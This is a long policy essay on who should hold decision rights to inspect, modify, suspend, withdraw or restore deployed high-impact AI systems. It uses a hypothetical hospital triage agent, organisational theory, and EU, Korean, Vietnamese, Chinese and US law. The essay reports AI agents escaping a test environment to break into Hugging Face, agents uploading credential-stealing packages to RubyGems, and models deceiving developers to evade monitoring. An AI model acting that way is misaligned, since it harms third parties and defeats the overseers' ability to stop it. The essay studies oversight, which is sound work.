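# Who should hold lasting decision rights over high-impact AI systems after deployment

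## What it means to hold a decision right over a deployed AI system

A decision right is recognised authority to make one kind of decision, such as grounding an aircraft or discharging a patient. For an AI system already in use, the decisions include changing it, limiting what people may do with it, switching it off and allowing it to run again. Such a right can come from a statute, a contract, a company's charter or simply ownership of the computers. The question of who should hold these rights, and for how long, arises because AI systems can keep changing after release. The developer, the firm that trains a model and usually runs it, keeps issuing new versions. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority, connects it to records and accounts. Either can change how the system affects people who have no dealings with either of them.

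Decision rights are harder to define for agentic systems, which act through tools and accounts with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes control over these systems as divided among models, tools, cloud services, deployers and users, so that halting activity at one point may leave it running at another.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut foreign nationals off from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it went further than the order and withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to.

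### The separate rights inside "control"

In a hypothetical case, a group of six hospitals uses an AI agent to triage emergency patients. The agent reads the nurse's notes and the vital signs, ranks arrivals by urgency and orders the first tests. The software firm that sells the agent pays another company for access to its frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The software runs on a third company's cloud. After the model developer releases a new version, the agent starts to rank older patients with chest pain too low.

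"Control" over this agent comes to at least eight rights, and nothing forces them into the same hands.

| Right | What its holder may do | A possible holder in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | See logs and test results, and run tests | Health regulator; the hospitals' safety team |
| Modify | Change the model, its instructions or its tools | Model developer (the model); software firm (the rest) |
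| Restrict | Forbid some uses while others go on | Hospital group, for instance for patients over 65 |
| Suspend | Halt the agent for a time | Physician on duty |
| Withdraw | Remove it from use | Software firm; regulator |
| Restore | Let a halted agent run again | Regulator, on new evidence |
| Retire | End a system or model version for good | Model developer |
| Reassign | Change who holds any of these rights | The parties, by contract; a legislature, by statute |

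The rights differ in reach as well as in kind. The physician can stop the agent within seconds, but in only one of the six emergency departments. The model developer can withdraw the faulty version from every customer, but that would also switch off software unrelated to triage. Retirement has its own row because developers retire old versions for ordinary commercial reasons, and a hospital can lose a model it has spent a year validating.

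There is a good argument for giving the right to restore a system to someone other than the person who can suspend it. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting. They propose that narrow, pre-authorised restrictions should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restoration should require new evidence and independent approval. They offer this as a default for debate and have not tested it. The asymmetry is weaker in a hospital, because halting the agent in flu season can also hurt patients if the group has let go the nurses who used to do the ranking.

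The last row is the easiest to overlook. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) distinguishes who decides from who may change the decider, and the power to change the decider can shift without anyone noticing. Han and Boyle give the example of an update that lets software dispatchers in a delivery network delegate their authority. Deliveries speed up, but a delegate can now bypass the checkpoint where a supervisor could have intervened. In the triage case, an equivalent update would let the agent pass bookings to a second agent that the hospital's off-switch can't stop. Han and Boyle want every such decision to have a named owner, but concede that ownership is hardest to settle where agents span several organisations, as they do here.

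### Who proposes and who approves

Each of these decisions also has stages. Someone proposes the new model version, someone approves it, someone installs it and someone checks how it performs. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, called these stages initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

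Fama and Jensen asked why large companies survive when their managers make decisions without bearing much of the resulting gain or loss. Their answer is that these companies give the management and the control of any important decision to different people. Managers propose and execute decisions, while a board ratifies and monitors them and can dismiss the managers. One person may manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive management and control of the same one.

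Separating decision-making from control has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what they call specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. When one or a few people hold all of this knowledge, it is efficient for them to both make and control decisions, and the safeguard is to make them bear the financial results, as the owners of a small firm do. When the knowledge is spread across an organisation, the people who hold it need to make decisions, and separate control guards against abuse.

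In the hospital case, the software firm would initiate and implement the change of model version, and the hospital group's clinical safety committee would ratify it and monitor the error rate. However, Fama and Jensen studied private organisations based on voluntary contracts, where separating these roles protects those who take the residual profit or loss, and a patient in an ambulance has signed no contract. Fama and Jensen's reasoning about self-approval still applies reasonably well, but their evidence that organisations built this way survive competition offers weaker support here, since a firm can survive for a long time while its harms fall on outsiders.

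### The right on paper and the decision in fact

A committee may have the right to reject proposals and still approve every one it receives. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority when others have better information.

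Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior learns the payoffs with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, each at a private cost that rises with effort. If the superior learns them, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends *his* favourite. She accepts it, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse and because his choice is worth something to her on average. That value is αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferred project serves her. Her expected payoff is therefore

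E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. Take E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, two made-up values. Her judgement settles 10% of cases and his settles 81%, although she could overrule him in every one. (In the remaining 9% neither knows anything and nothing happens.)

According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority moves down to subordinates when a superior has too much to supervise, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must all agree. A regulator overseeing hundreds of AI systems with an hour to act would meet at least the first two conditions. In the hospital, the medical director may have a contractual right to suspend the agent, but only the software firm can read the logs needed to tell whether the agent caused the ranking errors. If she leaves the agent running because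 the firm reports no problems, the firm has in effect made the decision.

Strengthening the formal right may not solve the problem. In the model, giving the subordinate formal authority gives him more reason to investigate but reduces the superior's control. And where their interests diverge sharply, a subordinate may tell a superior less if she can use the information against him. A stronger right to suspend could therefore lead the firm to report less, unless it comes with a right to inspect. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, draw on this theory to propose giving each right to whoever has both the relevant information and accountability, which may mean different holders for different rights. Their review covers only scheduling software. They found working systems that allocate the rights in different ways, but no measurement of whether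 matching rights more closely to information and accountability improves results.

### Answering for the decision

The holder of a decision right can misuse it or fail to use it, so the holder needs to be accountable to someone. In everyday use, "accountability" loosely means something close to good behaviour. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements does not count as accountability under this definition. The consequences can be informal, and they only have to be possible.

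Transparency alone does not meet this definition of accountability, because publishing information does not make the publisher answer to any particular forum. The software firm can be transparent by posting its error rates on a website, but it becomes accountable when it must explain them to a health regulator that can question and fine it.

Accountability is also narrower than control, which includes orders given in advance. A regulator that can order the firm to turn off the triage agent has control over the firm. The regulator's own accountability depends on whether a court or a parliament can make it explain why it acted or waited.

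Two of the complications Bovens describes apply directly to AI supply chains. The first is "many hands", where outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a bad outcome, so each of the four companies and hospitals behind the triage agent can blame another. The second is "many eyes", where one actor faces several forums that apply different criteria, so the hospital group may satisfy its auditors and still lose in court.

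### When a right is durable

A decision right is durable if it stays in force when the model version, the owner or supplier, or the government changes, and when using the right would seriously harm its holder's interests.

The most frequent change to a deployed system is a new version. If the hospital's approval names one version of the model, the hospital must either run the next version without approval or go without an agent. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a certification standard, offers one solution. It treats permission as a continuing state, which the certifier can suspend or revoke on grounds that include the system changing beyond its approved scope. The decision right then continues to apply as the system changes.

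Suppose a larger company buys the software firm and moves the agent onto its own model. The hospital's old contractual rights may or may not bind the buyer, depending on how they are worded. Even if they do, a right to leave is of little use to a hospital that has no feasible alternative. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) counts an alternative as feasible only for a specified decision, with acceptable service, available resources and a time horizon. Keeping an alternative available requires interoperable interfaces, rehearsed migrations and staff who remember how to do the work, all of which may reduce efficiency in the short run.

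A change of government can end a decision right through repeal or neglect. The American testing agreements survived such a change, but they fell short of a decision right because they depended on the firms' consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. According to Perez, the agreements carried over when the next administration rebuilt the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by May 2026 they extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI. When OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request in June 2026, it did so under protest and without a legal order.

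A holder who formally keeps a decision right may also fail to use it because the consequences of switching the system off are too serious. A medical director whose hospitals no longer have enough triage nurses may see the danger and still leave the agent on. So may a developer who would lose a large customer, or a minister who would have to explain closed emergency departments. Better information, the remedy that Aghion and Tirole's model suggests, does not help a holder who already knows about the danger.

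### Which systems count as high-impact

A high-impact AI system is one whose failure or misuse could seriously harm many people, or people's health, safety or basic rights. Statutes define the category differently, based on either how a system is used or the size of the model or its developer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026 (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, 2025). These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending, and the government can add others by decree.

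A system on the list does not automatically qualify as high-impact. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) explains that official guidelines also consider its actual potential for harm. A system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but more likely falls inside if the review is largely a rubber stamp. This is close to asking who has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. For medical devices, the guidelines instead use the device's official classification. The criteria are narrow, and *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported the government's view that no domestic service yet qualified when the Act took effect.

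The European Union's AI Act also classifies AI systems by their use. Its "high-risk" class covers AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, when the product needs outside assessment. It also covers systems for listed purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, unless they pose no significant risk.

American state law regulates frontier models by size. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Korea has a compute threshold of the same magnitude alongside its use-based rule, but the compute rule applies to developers only if the model is also state of the art and could have widespread effects.

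The criterion a rule uses to define its scope determines which parties it covers when something goes wrong. A use-based rule covers the triage agent but may do little to regulate the underlying model, while a compute threshold covers the model's developer but not the hospital. Korea's guidelines partly close this gap. Eichen reports that a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system legally counts as a developer, so the software firm could not pass all its duties back to the model's developer.

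### Public and contractual licences

The word "licence" covers two different arrangements. A public licence is conditional permission from a public authority to develop or operate something, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Drivers and nuclear plants need one. A contractual licence is permission from the owner of a model to use it on stated terms. The software firm in the hospital case has a contractual licence from the model developer, and the hospital group has another from the software firm.

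Contractual and statutory licences differ in whose interests their conditions serve. A model owner can write terms that let it end access if a customer doesn't pay or competes with its products. The hospital's patients are party to neither contract. A licensing authority has to act for the purposes set by its statute, and people outside the agreement may be able to challenge its actions. Contractual licences also depend on the owner keeping control of the model. If a model has open weights, meaning its parameters are published so that anyone can copy and run them, ending a licence makes further use unlawful but does not shut the model down.

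Legislatures sometimes use private licences for public ends. One of the stop provisions Perez surveyed works by revoking a licensee's right to use a system. This differs from a general requirement to hold a public licence for frontier models. The US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing of their development.

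The triage agent could need both a public licence and access granted by the model developer, and it can have one without the other. Suppose the health regulator is satisfied with new test results and restores the agent's public licence, but the model developer has meanwhile ended the software firm's access. The agent stays off even though the regulator has used its right to restore it.

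## Who can change or stop a deployed system under present law

Few laws written for AI give anyone the power to stop a running system. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found a binding requirement to stop in seven. Only three of these apply to a system in operation, while the other four apply to a service or to someone's use of a system. Outside these seven, public bodies have to rely on laws written for other problems.

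Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and companies' safety policies. He included enacted rules that had not yet taken effect. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a type of output, such as intimate deepfakes. He counted a provision if it gave someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. Suspending a single user did not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

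The ratio of seven in forty depends a good deal on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state statutes on companion chatbots, which address one problem in much the same way and contain no duty to stop. Counting them as one entry gives seven in 28, and nine of those 28 are technical standards or corporate commitments that are mostly non-binding. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete, but Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute in July 2026, so covering more countries would not necessarily add many stopping powers.

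### The European Union's chain of powers

The EU AI Act divides the power to stop a deployed system among several parties. In the hospital case, the software firm is the triage agent's "provider", the Act's term for the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. The hospital group is the "deployer". The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

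| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 14(4)(e): stop button | The deployer's human overseer | The overseer's judgement | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 in regulated products |
| Art. 26(5): suspending use | Deployer | Reason to think that use as instructed presents a risk | As above |
| Art. 20(1): correcting, disabling, withdrawing or recalling a system | Provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | As above |
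| Arts. 79–83: ordering correction, withdrawal or recall | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | A finding of risk or non-compliance | August 2, 2026 |
| Art. 93(1)(c): restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | August 2, 2026 |

The Act requires the software firm to build the agent with a stop button, so that the person overseeing it at the hospital can interrupt it and bring it to "a halt in a safe state". No public authority has any power over the button. The Act does not define a safe state. For a triage agent, it could mean handing the queue back to a nurse, but someone would still have to confirm or cancel the tests the agent had already ordered.

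The hospital group has both a right and a duty to suspend the agent. It must monitor the agent against the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may put people at risk, it must suspend its own use and notify both the firm and the authority. Perez objects that the regulated party decides for itself whether that condition is met. The software firm writes the instructions, and the hospital group has no independent way to find risks the instructions omit. The suspension also covers only the hospital group's own use, so other customers will go on using a faulty version until the firm or an authority acts.

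The software firm must act once it has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act. This duty depends on a breach of the rules rather than a danger to patients, so the firm might argue that it need not recall an agent that meets every formal requirement but ranks some patients poorly.

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce safety rules for ordinary products, can overrule the companies. When an authority finds that a non-compliant system presents a risk, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict or recall the system. If that measure proves justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as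 a missing CE mark.

Perez classifies these as powers over a system's presence on the market, not over its operation. The two overlap in practice, because the Act defines recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. An authority could get the triage agent switched off in all six emergency departments by recalling it. But it would have to work through the firm, and the process could take days or weeks, whereas the physician on duty needs seconds.

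The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved part of this work to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of providers whose system runs on a model they also developed, and of providers of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products. The AI Office must notify the national authority before banning or recalling a system in that country. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but may wait up to four months for an answer.

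In the hospital case, a national authority would therefore supervise the software firm's agent, while the Commission would supervise the model it runs on. If the model's developer sold its own triage agent, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model, unless the agent counted as a medical device.

Among the forty instruments, Perez found only one binding provision that applies to a general-purpose model itself. Under article 93(1)(c), the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model on their own initiative if they cannot judge its systemic risks acceptable.

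However, this power concerns models on the European market. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act's application to such models is uncertain. Withdrawing a model from the market does little to stop a dangerous copy running inside the company that made it.

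The Act also does little to coordinate the parties. It specifies who must notify whom, but not the order in which they must act, and Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

### Which European powers apply now

The stop button, the deployer's duty and the provider's duty all belong to Chapter III of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus delayed most of that chapter's obligations, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (those on the Act's list of high-risk purposes). The original date was August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the new date for AI embedded in regulated products is August 2, 2028.

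Perez counts three instruments that reach a system in operation. The EU AI Act is one of them, because of the stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend. Those provisions are delayed until December 2027, so until then only the Korean and Vietnamese laws reach a running system in his sense.

The market surveillance articles come from a different part of the Act and have applied since August 2, 2026. They probably have little effect yet on most high-risk systems, because an authority can hardly penalise a firm for lacking documents it does not yet need. Article 82 looks more useful because it does not depend on a breach, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for that class are on hold. The Act's outright prohibitions are already enforceable. National governments have also been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly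 told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, together with powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a spokesman answered that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).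 These accounts describe information-gathering and a public warning, but no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission also has to learn of a problem before it can act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but LawAI points out that legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose. The definition covers death and serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means physical objects, a cyberattack by a model may fall outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts or companies. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of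 software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some designed to steal users' credentials.

### How the provider's duties can move to another firm

Under article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that system.

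Suppose the hospital group renames the triage agent after itself and offers it to two neighbouring hospitals. The group now has the provider's duty to correct, disable or recall the agent. But the software firm still maintains the code, and the model runs on servers the group has never had access to. The group can disconnect its own departments and tell its neighbours to do the same, but it cannot repair the ranking error or restore the earlier model version. Perez concludes that article 25 can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

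One reason for the rule is that the company that changes a system's purpose usually knows most about the new use. Another is that it would be unfair to hold a supplier responsible for a product that someone else has made riskier. The original provider must also help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this means handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. The parties can allocate duties differently by contract, and the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its own obligations for the model whatever happens to the system built on it.

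None of this help has to include stopping a system. The duty to cooperate is meant to help companies comply with the Act, above all with the assessment of a system before it goes on the market. A separate paragraph requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it does not cover their duties to each other when a system has to be halted. An original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 is part of the postponed chapter, so companies that want to fill these gaps in their contracts have until December 2027.

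### Emergency powers in Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which predates the AI Basic Act, has provided an emergency shutdown power since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Use of this power does not depend on the company's own assessment of its product, which is rare among the instruments Perez examined.

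The weakness is that nobody has to build in shutdown measures. The science minister may publish and recommend them, but a company that receives a request may still have nothing to activate. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body behind it, could handle a real emergency. Spreading the power could let the health ministry act on a hospital system without waiting for another ministry to agree, but several agencies could also each assume that another was dealing with it.

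The AI Basic Act did not strengthen the shutdown power. It mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision on research funding. It lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation has found one. Perez counts this order among his seven because a company may have to stop providing its system to comply.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, has been called the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping an AI system. Under article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. State agencies can require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

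That power applies only after an incident. A separate provision lets the state suspend or terminate a system that poses a risk of serious harm, so it could act before anyone is hurt. But this provision belongs to the transitional rules for systems that were already running when the law took effect, which have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health care, education and finance. The broader of Vietnam's two powers therefore seems set to lapse during 2027.

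### Service suspensions in China

Chinese regulators can order an AI service to stop, but the rules mainly aim to control information. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

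A second set of measures, on services that imitate human interaction, took effect on July 15, 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. Regulators may require it to suspend new registrations, and can order it to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. For a large company, losing the service would be a far heavier penalty than the fines, which run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, with the upper half for cases that harm people's life or health.

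Apart from this duty to keep records, Perez found no binding rule on what to preserve when a system stops. But investigators need the logs to find out what went wrong, and whoever decides on restoration needs their findings. In both sets of Chinese measures, the order applies to the service offered to the public, so the same model could continue to run for the company's own staff or under another product.

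### American reporting laws

No American law written for AI gives a public body the power to halt a running system. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was an export-control measure. The president and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not address stopping a system.

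State laws on frontier models mostly create duties to report. Under California's SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same wording for deception and requires reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither law authorizes the office that receives a report to interrupt the model, or specifies what the office should do with the report.

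California's officials may not learn much from the reports either. LawAI notes that three of SB 53's four categories of incident apply only after physical harm or very large damage has occurred. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company's computers will often not qualify. When an incident qualifies, the developer must give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, though other state agencies have general investigative powers. The governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a broader definition of an incident.

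California may still share the reports with the federal government, which has more power and has shown that it can find a legal route when it wants a model withdrawn. But a company cannot tell in advance which official might act on a report, or under which law.

The companion-chatbot statutes are similarly limited. They require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. A California bill that did not become law would have required the chatbot to stop responding after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the operator, so the decision would still have rested with the company.

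California's AI Transparency Act, the only American statute among Perez's seven, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the system's labelling of AI-generated content.

### General powers already used on AI

American agencies have halted or changed AI systems under laws not specific to AI. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits that Cruise, a driverless taxi company, needed to operate in the state, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two months later, the federal road safety regulator announced a recall of about two million Teslas over their automated steering. Tesla modified the system through a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, without taking the cars off the road.

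Courts have also suspended deployed systems or required changes to them. In 2022, a court suspended a facial recognition programme in São Paulo's metro stations. In 2020, an Italian court held that the delivery company Deliveroo had to change its algorithm for ranking riders because it was discriminatory. Such cases need a claimant who knows about the harm and can afford to sue.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained a facial recognition model on its users' photographs without proper consent. Deleting only the photographs would have left the company with the model, so in May 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric information Everalbum had collected. In 2024, the FTC obtained a court order requiring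 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition and any models derived from them, and banning it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

Deletion is a stronger remedy than suspension because it leaves nothing to restore. But the Everalbum order was based on how the company had obtained its data, not on any danger in the model. The same reasoning would be hard to apply to the triage agent if the companies behind it had trained it lawfully but it ranked patients badly.

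Both orders also rely on the company to report its own compliance. Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This gives executives a personal reason not to lie, but it does not let anyone else check. A company can quickly copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. Perez suggests that an agency could become able to verify deletion if it supervised a company continuously, whereas a court that issues a single order may lack both the access and the expertise.

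## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

The case for leaving decision rights with the developer starts from the fact that it has the weights, the logs and the staff who can read them. Outsiders struggle to verify that a developer has deleted a model for the same reason. The developer knows the model better than anyone else. It usually runs the servers, so it can restrict or withdraw a faulty version within minutes, while a European authority may need weeks. It can also use its charter to give powers to internal bodies that will outlast the chief executive. A regulator starts without that knowledge or control of the servers, and a new government can abolish it.

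Companies can also revise their rules faster than legislatures can. Anthropic published five versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and February 2026. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and has already had to postpone much of it. President Trump made a simpler case in September 2026, when he told journalists that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models and praised the developers' "self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

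### Knowledge and speed

The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports much of this case. According to Perez, Anthropic had released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government's order reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable down. An agency could have ordered the withdrawal and the repair that followed, but it would have needed Anthropic to carry them out.

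The break-in at Hugging Face a month later reflects much less well on OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, when one would expect a developer to watch closely. Yet it was Hugging Face that detected and stopped the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI knew a great deal about what its models could do, but Perez notes that it took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

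Some of the relevant knowledge may also not have reached the people in charge. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Aghion and Tirole's problem of the poorly informed superior can therefore arise inside the developer too.

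In the hospital case, the model developer could restore the previous version for every customer within minutes. But it would probably not notice the triage agent's ranking errors, because it does not see the patients as the nurses do. The developer has a strong claim to the right to modify a model, but a weaker claim to be the only party that decides when something has gone wrong. Because it controls the servers, it can also retire a model that customers still depend on. Even with that control, it may not be able to halt everything an agent has set in motion elsewhere.

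### Who can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company completed its stock market listing in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for that listing, describes special shares held by two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove the directors in a majority of the board's authorised seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Neither body's special shares carry a right to profits.

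The Trust is better placed than the founders' share to outlast today's executives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

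However, the Trust has no direct power over a model. If the trustees became convinced that a running model was dangerous and the chief executive disagreed, they could advise him to withdraw it. If he refused, they would need their directors to overrule or dismiss him, and if the directors hesitated, the trustees would have to replace them first. This process could work for a slow-moving danger but is unlikely to work for one that requires action within hours.

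An empty seat can weaken the Trust further. In October 2026, before the listing, the board had seven seats, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the Trust had filled only three of its four. The other shareholders had filled all three of theirs. The company's charter let the chief executive break ties, so if the Trust's three directors had voted to overrule him and the other three had voted against it, he would have won.

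The Trust's power also has limits that outsiders cannot fully check. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four sitting trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. But independence and stature may matter as much as technical expertise when trustees have to stand up to a chief executive.

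OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to stopping a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business arm. That arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

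These terms are harder to abandon than a corporate policy because OpenAI agreed to them with public officials and must notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance. The arrangement supports the argument that internal bodies can last, but it is weaker evidence that a developer can bind itself on its own, because some of the arrangement's durability comes from public authorities.

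Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It is part of Alphabet, whose two founders control just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under version 3, published in September 2025, a model that reaches such a level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

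| Body | Main power | Power over a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Indirect, through its directors |
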